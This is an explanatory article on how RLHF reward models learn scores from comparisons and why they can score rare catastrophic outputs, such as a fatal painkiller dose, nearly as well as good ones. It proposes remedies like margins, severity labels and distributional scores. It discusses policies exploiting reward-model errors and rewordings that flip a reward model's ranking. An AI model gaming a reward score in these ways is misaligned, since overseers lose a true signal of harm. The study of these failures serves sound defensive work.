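# Reward models that miss rare catastrophic outputs: how the failure arises and how to train against it

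## How a reward score is learned and used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single number, called the score. Further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that get high scores. Researchers first applied the method to Atari games and similar tasks in 2017, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

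A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still give a very harmful answer almost the same score as a good one, particularly if its training data contained few harmful answers of that kind. These answers may be too rare to appear in testing but still occur every day across all the users of a large model. Researchers have proposed remedies at every stage of the training process, from how people label answers to how developers estimate the number of remaining failures.

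### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. They then freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and keep training another, called the policy. For each prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$.

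Annotators then compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark which is better. The usual reason for asking this way, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), is that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often say with confidence which of two is safer or more accurate. The amounts of data can be modest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method others followed, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final training. Annotators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

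To turn these choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on their score gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if each person perceives an output's true score plus random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that other noise distributions lead to other formulas, so Bradley–Terry may be the wrong one for a given set of annotators.

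The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the last word and produces one number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 when the preferred output leads by 3, and about 3 when it trails by 3. In effect, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, training moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data.

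The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change its result. Zhao concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of −2 might belong to a good answer to one question and a terrible answer to another, and no particular score marks where an output becomes unacceptable.

### Training the policy on the score

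With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce high-scoring outputs. They do not usually let it chase the score freely. The policy "may exploit reward-model errors", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, so the standard objective charges it for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

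The first term is the expected score, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

This objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

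where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first part, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. But the formula shows how the score changes the odds of a harmful output relative to an acceptable one for the same prompt. Training to the optimum divides those odds by $\exp(\text{score gap}/\beta)$, where the score gap is the acceptable output's score minus the harmful one's. A gap of about $7\beta$ makes the odds a thousand times smaller, and a gap of about $14\beta$ makes them a million times smaller.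 If the gap is zero, the odds stay where the reference model had them. If the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful output higher, training increases the odds.

Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, rearranges the formula for the same optimum to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities. It then fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method also misses anything the comparisons leave out.

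Most other training approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy writes an output $y$, the reward model scores it, and an update changes the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the policy-gradient update. $R$ is the score minus the KL charge for that output, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient is the direction that makes $y$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is a benchmark for the prompt, so that outputs above it become more likely and outputs below it less likely. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy. It does not change them on average, as Lambert shows, provided that $b$ does not depend on the output under judgement. (The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient term averages to zero over its own outputs.)

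A common choice is to sample several outputs for one prompt and set each output's baseline $b$ to the average reward of the others. Suppose four outputs get rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −6. The last has a baseline of 2, so its $R - b$ is −8 and the update sharply lowers its probability. For each of the others, $R - b$ is about +2.7. If all four had scored 2, every difference would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO build on this update and also limit how far one batch can move the policy.

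### Where learned scores remain in use

In 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages, and much of the rest of training uses rewards that a program can check. *DCRL* (2026) cites two typical cases: DeepSeekMath compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and CodeRL runs generated programs against tests. These checks need no reward model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. Such training raised the score of Nemotron 3.5 Super, an NVIDIA model, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%.

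Rubrics are a middle option between checks and learned scores. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the output on each one, and a formula combines the results into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends training to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the judge. Developers may have to train the judge too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge on the median marks of several leading models before using it to score a policy.

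Preference scores are still used mainly for qualities that no one can write an automatic check for, such as tone, conversational helpfulness and some kinds of safety. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks, followed by a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model is a large language model that compares every pair of sampled outputs, and the training data include a synthetic safety set. But the boundary between learned and checkable rewards is not fixed, since *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) places safety and chat in one checkable-reward stage alongside mathematics and code. Learned scores are also used outside language models, for instance to train diffusion models that generate images.

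Checkable rewards can also miss catastrophic outputs. A test that gives 1 to a correct program also gives 1 to a program that passes and then deletes the user's files, unless it checks for that. The KL penalty is also becoming less common. Lambert reports that many developers switch it off when training models to reason, and the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs had none. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum above puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so errors in those outputs' scores matter more.

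### What "catastrophic" and "rare" mean

A catastrophic output does far more harm than ordinary quality could make up for. For example, a parent might ask how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the model might reply, clearly and kindly, with ten times the safe dose. A thousand other clear, kind answers would not compensate for that one. Similarly, a model that acts on a computer might run a command that wipes a hospital's records.

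Catastrophic outputs are rare if the policy produces them too seldom for them to appear reliably in the samples that developers train on or test. They can still happen often when a service produces many outputs. If one output in a million is catastrophic, a service that produces a billion outputs a day produces a thousand catastrophic ones a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a rate of one in a billion. Even at one in a million, a test of 10,000 outputs would find no catastrophic outputs about 99 times in 100.

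Rare catastrophic outputs also have little effect on a policy's average score, even when the reward model scores them correctly. Suppose ordinary outputs score about 1 and a catastrophic one scores −1,000. If the policy produces the catastrophic output once in a million samples, its expected score falls by about 0.001, far less than a small change in style could add.

### Three kinds of spread

Scores and judgements vary in several ways that are easy to confuse. The parent's question about the painkiller can illustrate all of them.

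One policy gives many different outputs to the same prompt, each with its own score. The standard objective depends only on the mean of these scores, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) calls the value of the prompt. Two policies can share a mean of 1 even though one always writes decent answers and the other usually writes slightly better ones but occasionally recommends a fatal dose. They differ in the spread of scores across their outputs, which labelling more data does not reduce unless the policy changes.

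Label disagreement occurs when annotators judge the same output differently. If an answer gives a parent the right dose but does not tell them to call a doctor, some annotators will think it admirably direct and others careless. Asking more people measures the split more precisely but does not remove it. The split may matter a great deal, because the one dissenter out of ten might be the pharmacist who noticed a dangerous interaction. Zhao warns that a majority label can hide serious harms to a minority, and that averaging can erase what one needs to keep.

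Model ignorance also concerns a single output, but it comes from missing evidence. If no annotator compared answers that state the dose in an unfamiliar unit, many different scores for such an answer fit the data equally well. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons could agree closely about ordinary dosing answers but disagree about this one. Adding comparisons that include such answers does reduce this disagreement.

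A plain reward model outputs only a score, so a 0.4 might belong to an answer that everyone finds mediocre, one that splits opinion, or one unlike anything in the training data. Mixing up the causes leads to the wrong remedy. Collecting more comparisons will not settle a real dispute about values, and a perfectly accurate reward model will not help if developers look only at the policy's average score.

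### How the failure arises

The failure develops in three steps. First, the labels lose severity, because a comparison records which output was better but not by how much. The fatal dose and a slightly clumsy answer can both be labeled only as the loser of a pair, and the reward model may then score both about equally far below the winners of their pairs.

The policy then learns to avoid harm only where the score penalises it. Under the formula for the optimum, the score gap determines how far training suppresses a catastrophic output, and a small gap leaves the output's odds close to those in the reference model. In practice, even a very large gap may not suppress the output, because the update acts directly only on outputs that the policy samples. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a batch size of 8,192, with 16 outputs for each prompt. A catastrophic output with a one-in-a-million chance would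 appear about once in 122 batches if the batch size counts outputs, or once in 8 if it counts prompts, and only if the training prompts include the kind that elicits it. The policy can still generalise from other penalised outputs, but the objective does not ensure that it does so in the right cases.

Where the reward model lacks data, its scores do not reliably guide the policy. If it scores a group of outputs about equally, their differences from the baseline are close to zero and training barely changes the policy. If the scores differ for reasons unrelated to harm, training changes the policy, but possibly in the wrong direction. Training can also make such cases more common. Zhao points out that the more strongly developers optimise a policy, the more it may produce outputs unlike those that people labelled, for which the reward model has to extrapolate.

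## What comparison labels lose about severity, and how to test for it

Suppose annotators compare two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the two improvements as equally important.

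### How label noise limits the score gap

Annotators sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong labels on a certain kind of pair, and let $d$ be the score gap between the better and the worse output. The expected loss for such a pair is

$$L(d) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

The first term falls as the gap widens and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 1-\varepsilon$, and therefore

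$$d^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The best-fitting gap is about 2.2 with 10% wrong labels, 4.6 with 1%, and 6.9 with 0.1%. A gap of 13.8 would require annotators to make only one mistake in a million. The severity of the harm does not appear in the formula, so an output ten times worse than a clumsy answer and one ten million times worse get the same gap if annotators mislabel both equally often. Some severe harms are easy to spot, which lowers $\varepsilon$ and widens the gap. The gap is narrower for harms that are hard to spot, such as a recommendation of ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, which looks fine to an annotator who does not know the safe dose.

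The parent who asked about the painkiller might get a good reply, a clumsy one or a catastrophic one. If people prefer the good reply to each of the others 99% of the time, the fitted model gives both the same score, 4.6 below the good reply's. It then predicts that people would split 50:50 between the clumsy reply and the catastrophic one.

Comparing the two bad replies directly helps somewhat, because it puts them in the right order. Suppose annotators pick the clumsy reply over the catastrophic one 99% of the time, and all three pairs appear equally often. No set of scores fits all three rates exactly, but in the best fit the clumsy reply scores about 3.9 below the good reply, and the catastrophic reply scores about 7.8 below the good reply. The catastrophic reply is twice as far down only because it ranks two places below the good reply instead of one, and it would get the same score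 if it were ten million times worse.

With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, a reward gap of 4.6 divides the catastrophic reply's odds by 99 at the optimum. Developers can divide them by a million by lowering β to about 0.33, but this also magnifies the reward model's errors.

Labels on safety questions can be wrong much more than 1% of the time. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of AI judges that mark responses as safe or unsafe, two annotators working independently from the same hazard categories disagreed on 29 of 200 responses. If both made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong about 8% of the time. The same error rate in comparisons would limit the gap to about 2.5. The sample included borderline responses, so annotators should do better on clear-cut catastrophes.

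Developers usually cannot observe the win rate of a particular pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare whole language models, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each. The reward model has to estimate win rates by generalising across similar pairs, so the limit on the gap depends on the error rate across all of them. If none of those labels is wrong, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The final gap then depends on when training stops and how strongly developers regularise the model, which again have nothing to do with harm.

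Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not measure the gaps between them accurately, because its purpose is to identify the best one. An ordinary binary classifier can do that as well as a Bradley–Terry model. This argument works when a system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score, but not for the standard training objective, where the size of the gap matters. Shrinking a gap from 20 to 2 preserves the order, but at β = 1 it makes the odds of the worse output about 65 million times higher at the optimum.

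### What the scores mean when people disagree

So far the annotators have agreed about which answer is better, apart from mistakes. When they really disagree, the fitted scores also lose how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They assume unlimited data in which every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. Under these assumptions they prove that the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count:

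$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. An output's Borda count is its average win rate. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

The theorem holds because, at the minimum of the loss, each output's average predicted win rate matches its average win rate in the data, apart from a small regularisation term that rises with the score. The predicted win rate also rises with the score, so scores and Borda counts put the outputs in the same order.

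The paper illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information, while the other 20% gain 100 units because they learn how to afford college. On average, users gain 19.2 units. But an answer that includes the information loses 80% of its comparisons with an otherwise identical answer that omits it, so the reward model scores it lower. A drug warning that matters only to patients with a rare allergy could disappear in the same way.

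Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why extreme harms count for so little. They show that an output's Borda count is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. For a patient with the allergy, an answer that would kill them might be at the bottom of the ranking and a merely useless answer one percentile above it. The Borda count would include only that one-percentile difference, whereas expected utility, which averages the actual values, would include the enormous difference in how bad the two answers are for the patient. They add that this is sometimes an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

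A majority's preference can also lose out, because an output's Borda count depends on the other outputs in the pool. Suppose 51% of people rank output B above A and C, many of them with a strong preference, while the other 49% rank B last, and 99% of all people prefer A to C. On average, A wins 74% of its comparisons and B wins 51%. The reward model therefore ranks A above B, even though a majority prefers B and B may have the higher expected utility.

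A better way of fitting comparisons would not solve this in general. If the gain for low-income students in the Pell Grant example were 1 unit instead of 100, every student would make the same choices and the comparison data would be identical, but users would lose 0.6 units on average instead of gaining. An algorithm that receives only comparisons must rank the answers the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any deterministic algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some population for which its ranking differs from the ranking by expected utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

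The problem remains even when the labels reflect a single developer's preferences. One language model might be better on a medical prompt and another on a request for a poem. Comparisons show which model does better on each prompt, but not which prompt matters more. Whitfill and Slocum use this to prove that no algorithm can always select the model the developer prefers from comparisons alone. Ordinary training does make trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

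A policy trained on comparisons can still do reasonably well on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes work on distortion, which measures how much welfare a policy can lose because its developers saw only comparisons. If annotators' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the smallest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

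Comparison learning does recover the order of expected utilities under some conditions. An output's value to a person can be written as its average value plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking is right if the deviations for different outputs are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution, such as a normal or uniform one. People may therefore disagree, but only to the same extent about every output. An answer that is harmless to most readers and fatal to a few breaks this condition, because its deviations are much more lopsided than those of an ordinary answer. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the order of the scores, and the gaps between them may be far from the real differences in value.

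### Why strong preferences make scores less stable

Collecting very clean labels on catastrophic outputs would widen the score gaps, but it would also make the scores more sensitive to small errors, because a small change in a win rate near 100% corresponds to a large change in the gap. If annotators rejected these outputs 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the gap would grow by 2.3. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point moves the gap by only 0.04.

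*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that when a model learns near-certain preferences, small changes in them can greatly change its other predictions. Suppose the data compare two acceptable answers, A and B, with the same catastrophic answer but never with each other. A wins 99% of its comparisons and B wins 98%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the preference between A and B by subtracting B's reward gap over the catastrophic answer from A's. If a training run learns a win rate of 98.01% for A and 98% for B, the model predicts an almost even split between A and B. If another run learns 99.99% for A and the same rate for B, the model gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) A difference of less than two percentage points in A's learned win rate therefore changes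 the prediction for A against B by almost fifty points.

They found similar jumps in a real language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training it with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third and left out all comparisons between the first and the third. Small changes in the data moved some of the trained model's preference probabilities from near 0 to near 1. Not all the jumps occurred where the theory predicted, and the researchers suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation contributed.

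Developers therefore have to choose between representing strong preferences faithfully, which makes scores elsewhere less stable, and weakening those preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that faithful representation may suit models used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, while weakened preferences may suit general-purpose models. Asking annotators to rank three or more outputs at once also reduces the sensitivity, but it costs more.

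### Labels that keep severity

Since comparisons do not contain severity, developers have to get it from somewhere else. A simple option is to add absolute labels, which mark each output as safe or unsafe and provide the zero point that comparisons lack. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for training a harm score on such labels alone. When developers train on pairs, a harmless reply can get an unsafe score because its partner was even safer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains its separate harm score on both comparisons and absolute labels, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons still dominate because they far outnumber the labels.

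Absolute labels also have problems. The annotators for *Certifiable Safe RLHF* mark a reply as unsafe if its information could cause harm, whatever the user's purpose, which could penalise a useful answer to a nurse or a security researcher. A binary label also doesn't show how severe the harm is. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a classifier trained on them will run into the same limit as before and learn log-odds of about 4.6 that an output is unsafe, whether the output is an insult or instructions for making a nerve agent.

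Graded ratings record severity in steps. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model grades outputs on four levels, from negligible to high, according to how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The paper uses these grades to evaluate trained models, but similar grades could label the training data for a reward model. The main weakness of such scales is that the top grade can include harms of very different severity. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a harm grade from 1 to 5 as part of its reward, and grade 5 covers any complete answer to a harmful request. Its examples include both slurs and malware. The numbers are also arbitrary. As Whitfill and Slocum note, an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. If developers want the top grade to count a million times more than the one below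 it, they have to choose that weight themselves.

A margin puts such a number into the loss. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, used the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where $m$ depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The usual argument for margins, as in *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), is that the standard loss treats all pairs alike, however different their quality. A large margin also raises the limit on the gap, to roughly $m + \ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. With 1% wrong labels, a margin of 15 raises it from 4.6 to about 19.6. A margin can express any degree of severity, then, but it also makes mistakes more costly. If an annotator accidentally marks the catastrophic output as the winner, the loss now pushes its score to at least 15 above that of the good one.

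Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. Training then fits the gap between the two answers' scores to the stated amount by minimising the squared error, so label noise no longer sets the same limit. The annotators said this took only 6–10% longer per pair than a plain comparison.

On held-out data, a version of DPO trained on the stated amounts predicted them with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. In a small experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts, it selected the annotators' overall preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In full training, the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, but when the researchers weighted each pair by its stated amount, the new method scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%.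 The new method did worse than ordinary DPO on style.

None of these experiments tested catastrophic outputs. After rescaling for each annotator, the amounts annotators offered had a single peak and few extreme values. In the paper's example of a high amount, one answer explains data structures and the other consists only of the error text "#NAME?". The annotators also did not have to pay what they offered. An annotator who does not notice that a dose is fatal will offer little to correct it.

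Another option is to keep ordinary comparisons but change which outputs annotators compare. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts can produce better reward models. Such comparisons could also help with severity, because annotators would compare an answer recommending a fatal dose with a bad poem, and the scores for different prompts would be tied to a common scale.

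Finally, developers can include more severe cases in the training data. Meta trained its safety reward model for *Llama 2* on a 90:10 mixture of safety and helpfulness data. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) adds pairs that differ in how seriously they violate a guideline. In its experiments, these pairs accounted for most of the improvement in ordering answers by severity. Much of the test data came from the same procedure, so the result may not extend to pairs built in other ways. *ARES* (2026) finds safety failures that the reward model misses and adds them to that model's training data. This raised accuracy on DoNotAnswer, a set of prompts that models should refuse, from 78.7% to 94.8%, while accuracy on chat and reasoning changed by less than half a point.

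Adding severe cases to the comparison data mainly reduces errors caused by too little data. It helps when the reward model ranks outputs in the wrong order, but it does not remove the limit on the score gap between catastrophic and milder outputs, because doubling the number of catastrophic pairs does not change the win rates that determine the gap. Widening the gap requires margins or labels that record how much worse one output is than another.

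### How to test for severity

Overall accuracy can hide all of these problems. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pairs, and 20 of them include a catastrophic output. A reward model that gets all 20 wrong might score 89.8%, instead of the 90% it would have scored by getting them right. A developer who picks reward models by accuracy would choose this model over one that gets all 20 right but judges style slightly worse, if the difference in style judgements outweighed those 0.2 percentage points.

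Severe cases therefore need a separate test set that developers keep out of training. The first thing to measure is recall, the share of catastrophic outputs that the reward model scores below the acceptable answers to the same prompt. In the example above, recall would be zero.

The second is the score gap. Two reward models could both have perfect recall, one with gaps of about 0.2 and the other with gaps of about 6. If β is 0.5, training to the optimum divides the odds of a catastrophic output by about 1.5 with the first reward model and by about 160,000 with the second. The smallest gaps matter more than the average, because a large gap on one catastrophic output doesn't suppress another. It also makes sense to divide the gaps by the β developers plan to use, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

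Many of the catastrophic outputs in the test set should be fluent and polite, so that the reward model cannot detect them by their style. For each prompt, the set should also include a clumsy but harmless answer. If the answer with the fatal dose scores no lower than the clumsy one, the reward model's scores don't reflect severity. The set also needs good answers on dangerous-sounding topics, because a reward model could reach perfect recall by giving low scores to anything that mentions medicine. Twenty cases are too few, because even a reward model that gets all 20 right could plausibly miss as many as one in seven such cases.

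### What benchmarks and stability studies have found

Most published benchmarks test how a reward model ranks answers, not how far apart it scores them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 450 safety prompts, each with one answer that declines the request and three that comply. A reward model passes a prompt if it scores the refusal highest. The leading models did so on about 88–97% of the prompts. The best one failed on about 14, and each failure lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the model preferred a mildly inappropriate answer or a catastrophic one.

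Another part of the benchmark does use score gaps. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. Part of a reward model's mark depends on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for right ones. Developers could apply the same test to acceptable and catastrophic outputs.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured the score gap between harmless and harmful text in an open reward model whose training data included 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. With other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher, on a range from about −8.5 to 6.2. At β = 1, a gap of that size would reduce the odds of a harmful output only about eightfold.

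In 26% of the pairs, the reward model also preferred the answer that people had rejected. Some of those labels are questionable, since a GPT-4 model often disagreed with them too. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made errors more likely. The reward model has only 435 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so newer ones may have wider gaps.

Small changes in wording can also narrow the score gap between the better and worse answers. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models for changes in confidence, the predicted probability that the better answer wins. Confidence falls when the score gap shrinks, even if the order stays right. The tests changed prompts and answers in ten ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. Confidence was stable for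 mathematics and code but much less stable for chat and safety. However, confidence is a coarse measure for severe cases, because score gaps of 7 and 20 both correspond to more than 99.9%.

Zang and colleagues then used each of ten of the reward models to train two policies, one on clean data and one on altered data. The less stable the reward model, the worse the altered-data policy did compared with the clean-data policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The experiment covered only general conversation, so it is indirect evidence about safety.

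Rewording can even reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started with harmlessness pairs that reward models had ranked correctly. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the words that most influenced each score with close equivalents, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. In one pair, which responds to a person who says they feel much better when they get drunk, rewording made an answer expressing pleasure at the drinking score higher than one suggesting breathing exercises. Beaver-7B, a reward model trained specifically for safety, was about as vulnerable as the others. Because the method searches for failures, it does not show how often they occur by chance. But policy training also searches for high-scoring outputs, and it might find some of the same weaknesses.

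The study's most effective repair adds a learned correction to the score, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the reward model's internal state into simpler features. When the researchers had appended misleading phrases, such as an assurance that a bad answer was safe, the repair restored the right order in 81–100% of harmlessness pairs, depending on the reward model. For reworded answers, it did so in only 21–65%.

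A stronger judge model may not catch the worst mistakes either. *Jev-as-a-Reward* examined ten responses that people had labelled harmful but the study's judge had confidently passed as safe. GPT-4o mini caught none. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one, and it was the same one. Where the original judge was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses. The samples are small, and some of the human labels could be wrong. But if developers built a test set of severe failures only from responses that AI judges flag, it would leave out most of these ten.

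## Predicting a range of scores where labels disagree

A reward model that outputs a single score combines all the annotators' opinions, so a lone objection, like that of the pharmacist who noticed a dangerous drug interaction, has little effect on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary scores rank outputs by average win rate, also proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each output. Developers can then train the policy on the low end of that distribution, so that an answer some people consider terrible scores badly even if most people like it.

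### How a reward model learns a spread from comparisons

In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, which define a normal distribution. To predict a comparison, it treats each output's score as an independent random draw. The predicted chance that one output wins is the chance that its draw is higher. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so the loss for a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

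$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_w) - \mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{s(y_w)^2 + s(y_l)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $t$.

The model has to infer the spread from the pattern of wins, because the labels don't include it. If people agree about an output, it nearly always beats much worse outputs and loses to much better ones. A divisive output sometimes beats excellent outputs and loses to poor ones. For example, if two outputs have mean scores 3 apart and standard deviations of 1, the one with the higher mean should win 98% of the time. If one of the standard deviations is 5 instead, this falls to 72%.

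The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to fixed, evenly spaced score levels. Its loss adds up the probability of every combination in which the winner's level is higher, and counts ties as half:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i,j} p_i(y_w)\, p_j(y_l)\left(\mathbf{1}[i>j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[i=j]\right)$$

This version can represent an output that some people love and others hate, by putting probability at both ends of the scale.

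Developers can rank outputs by a low quantile of either distribution. The 0.01 quantile is the score that 1% of draws fall below, which for a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33s$. It is about −3.7 for a reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and about −2.3 for a reply with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the second reply ranks higher despite its lower mean.

The predicted spreads also give a measure of how much the visible input explains:

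$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

The variance and the average are taken over outputs. If $r^2$ is 1, the prompt and output account for all the variation in scores. A lower value means something else affects the labels, such as who the annotator is.

### The 2023 experiment on jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both does not receive the criterion as an input. In the original data, however, it could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful replies. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed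 with the human labels 63% of the time.

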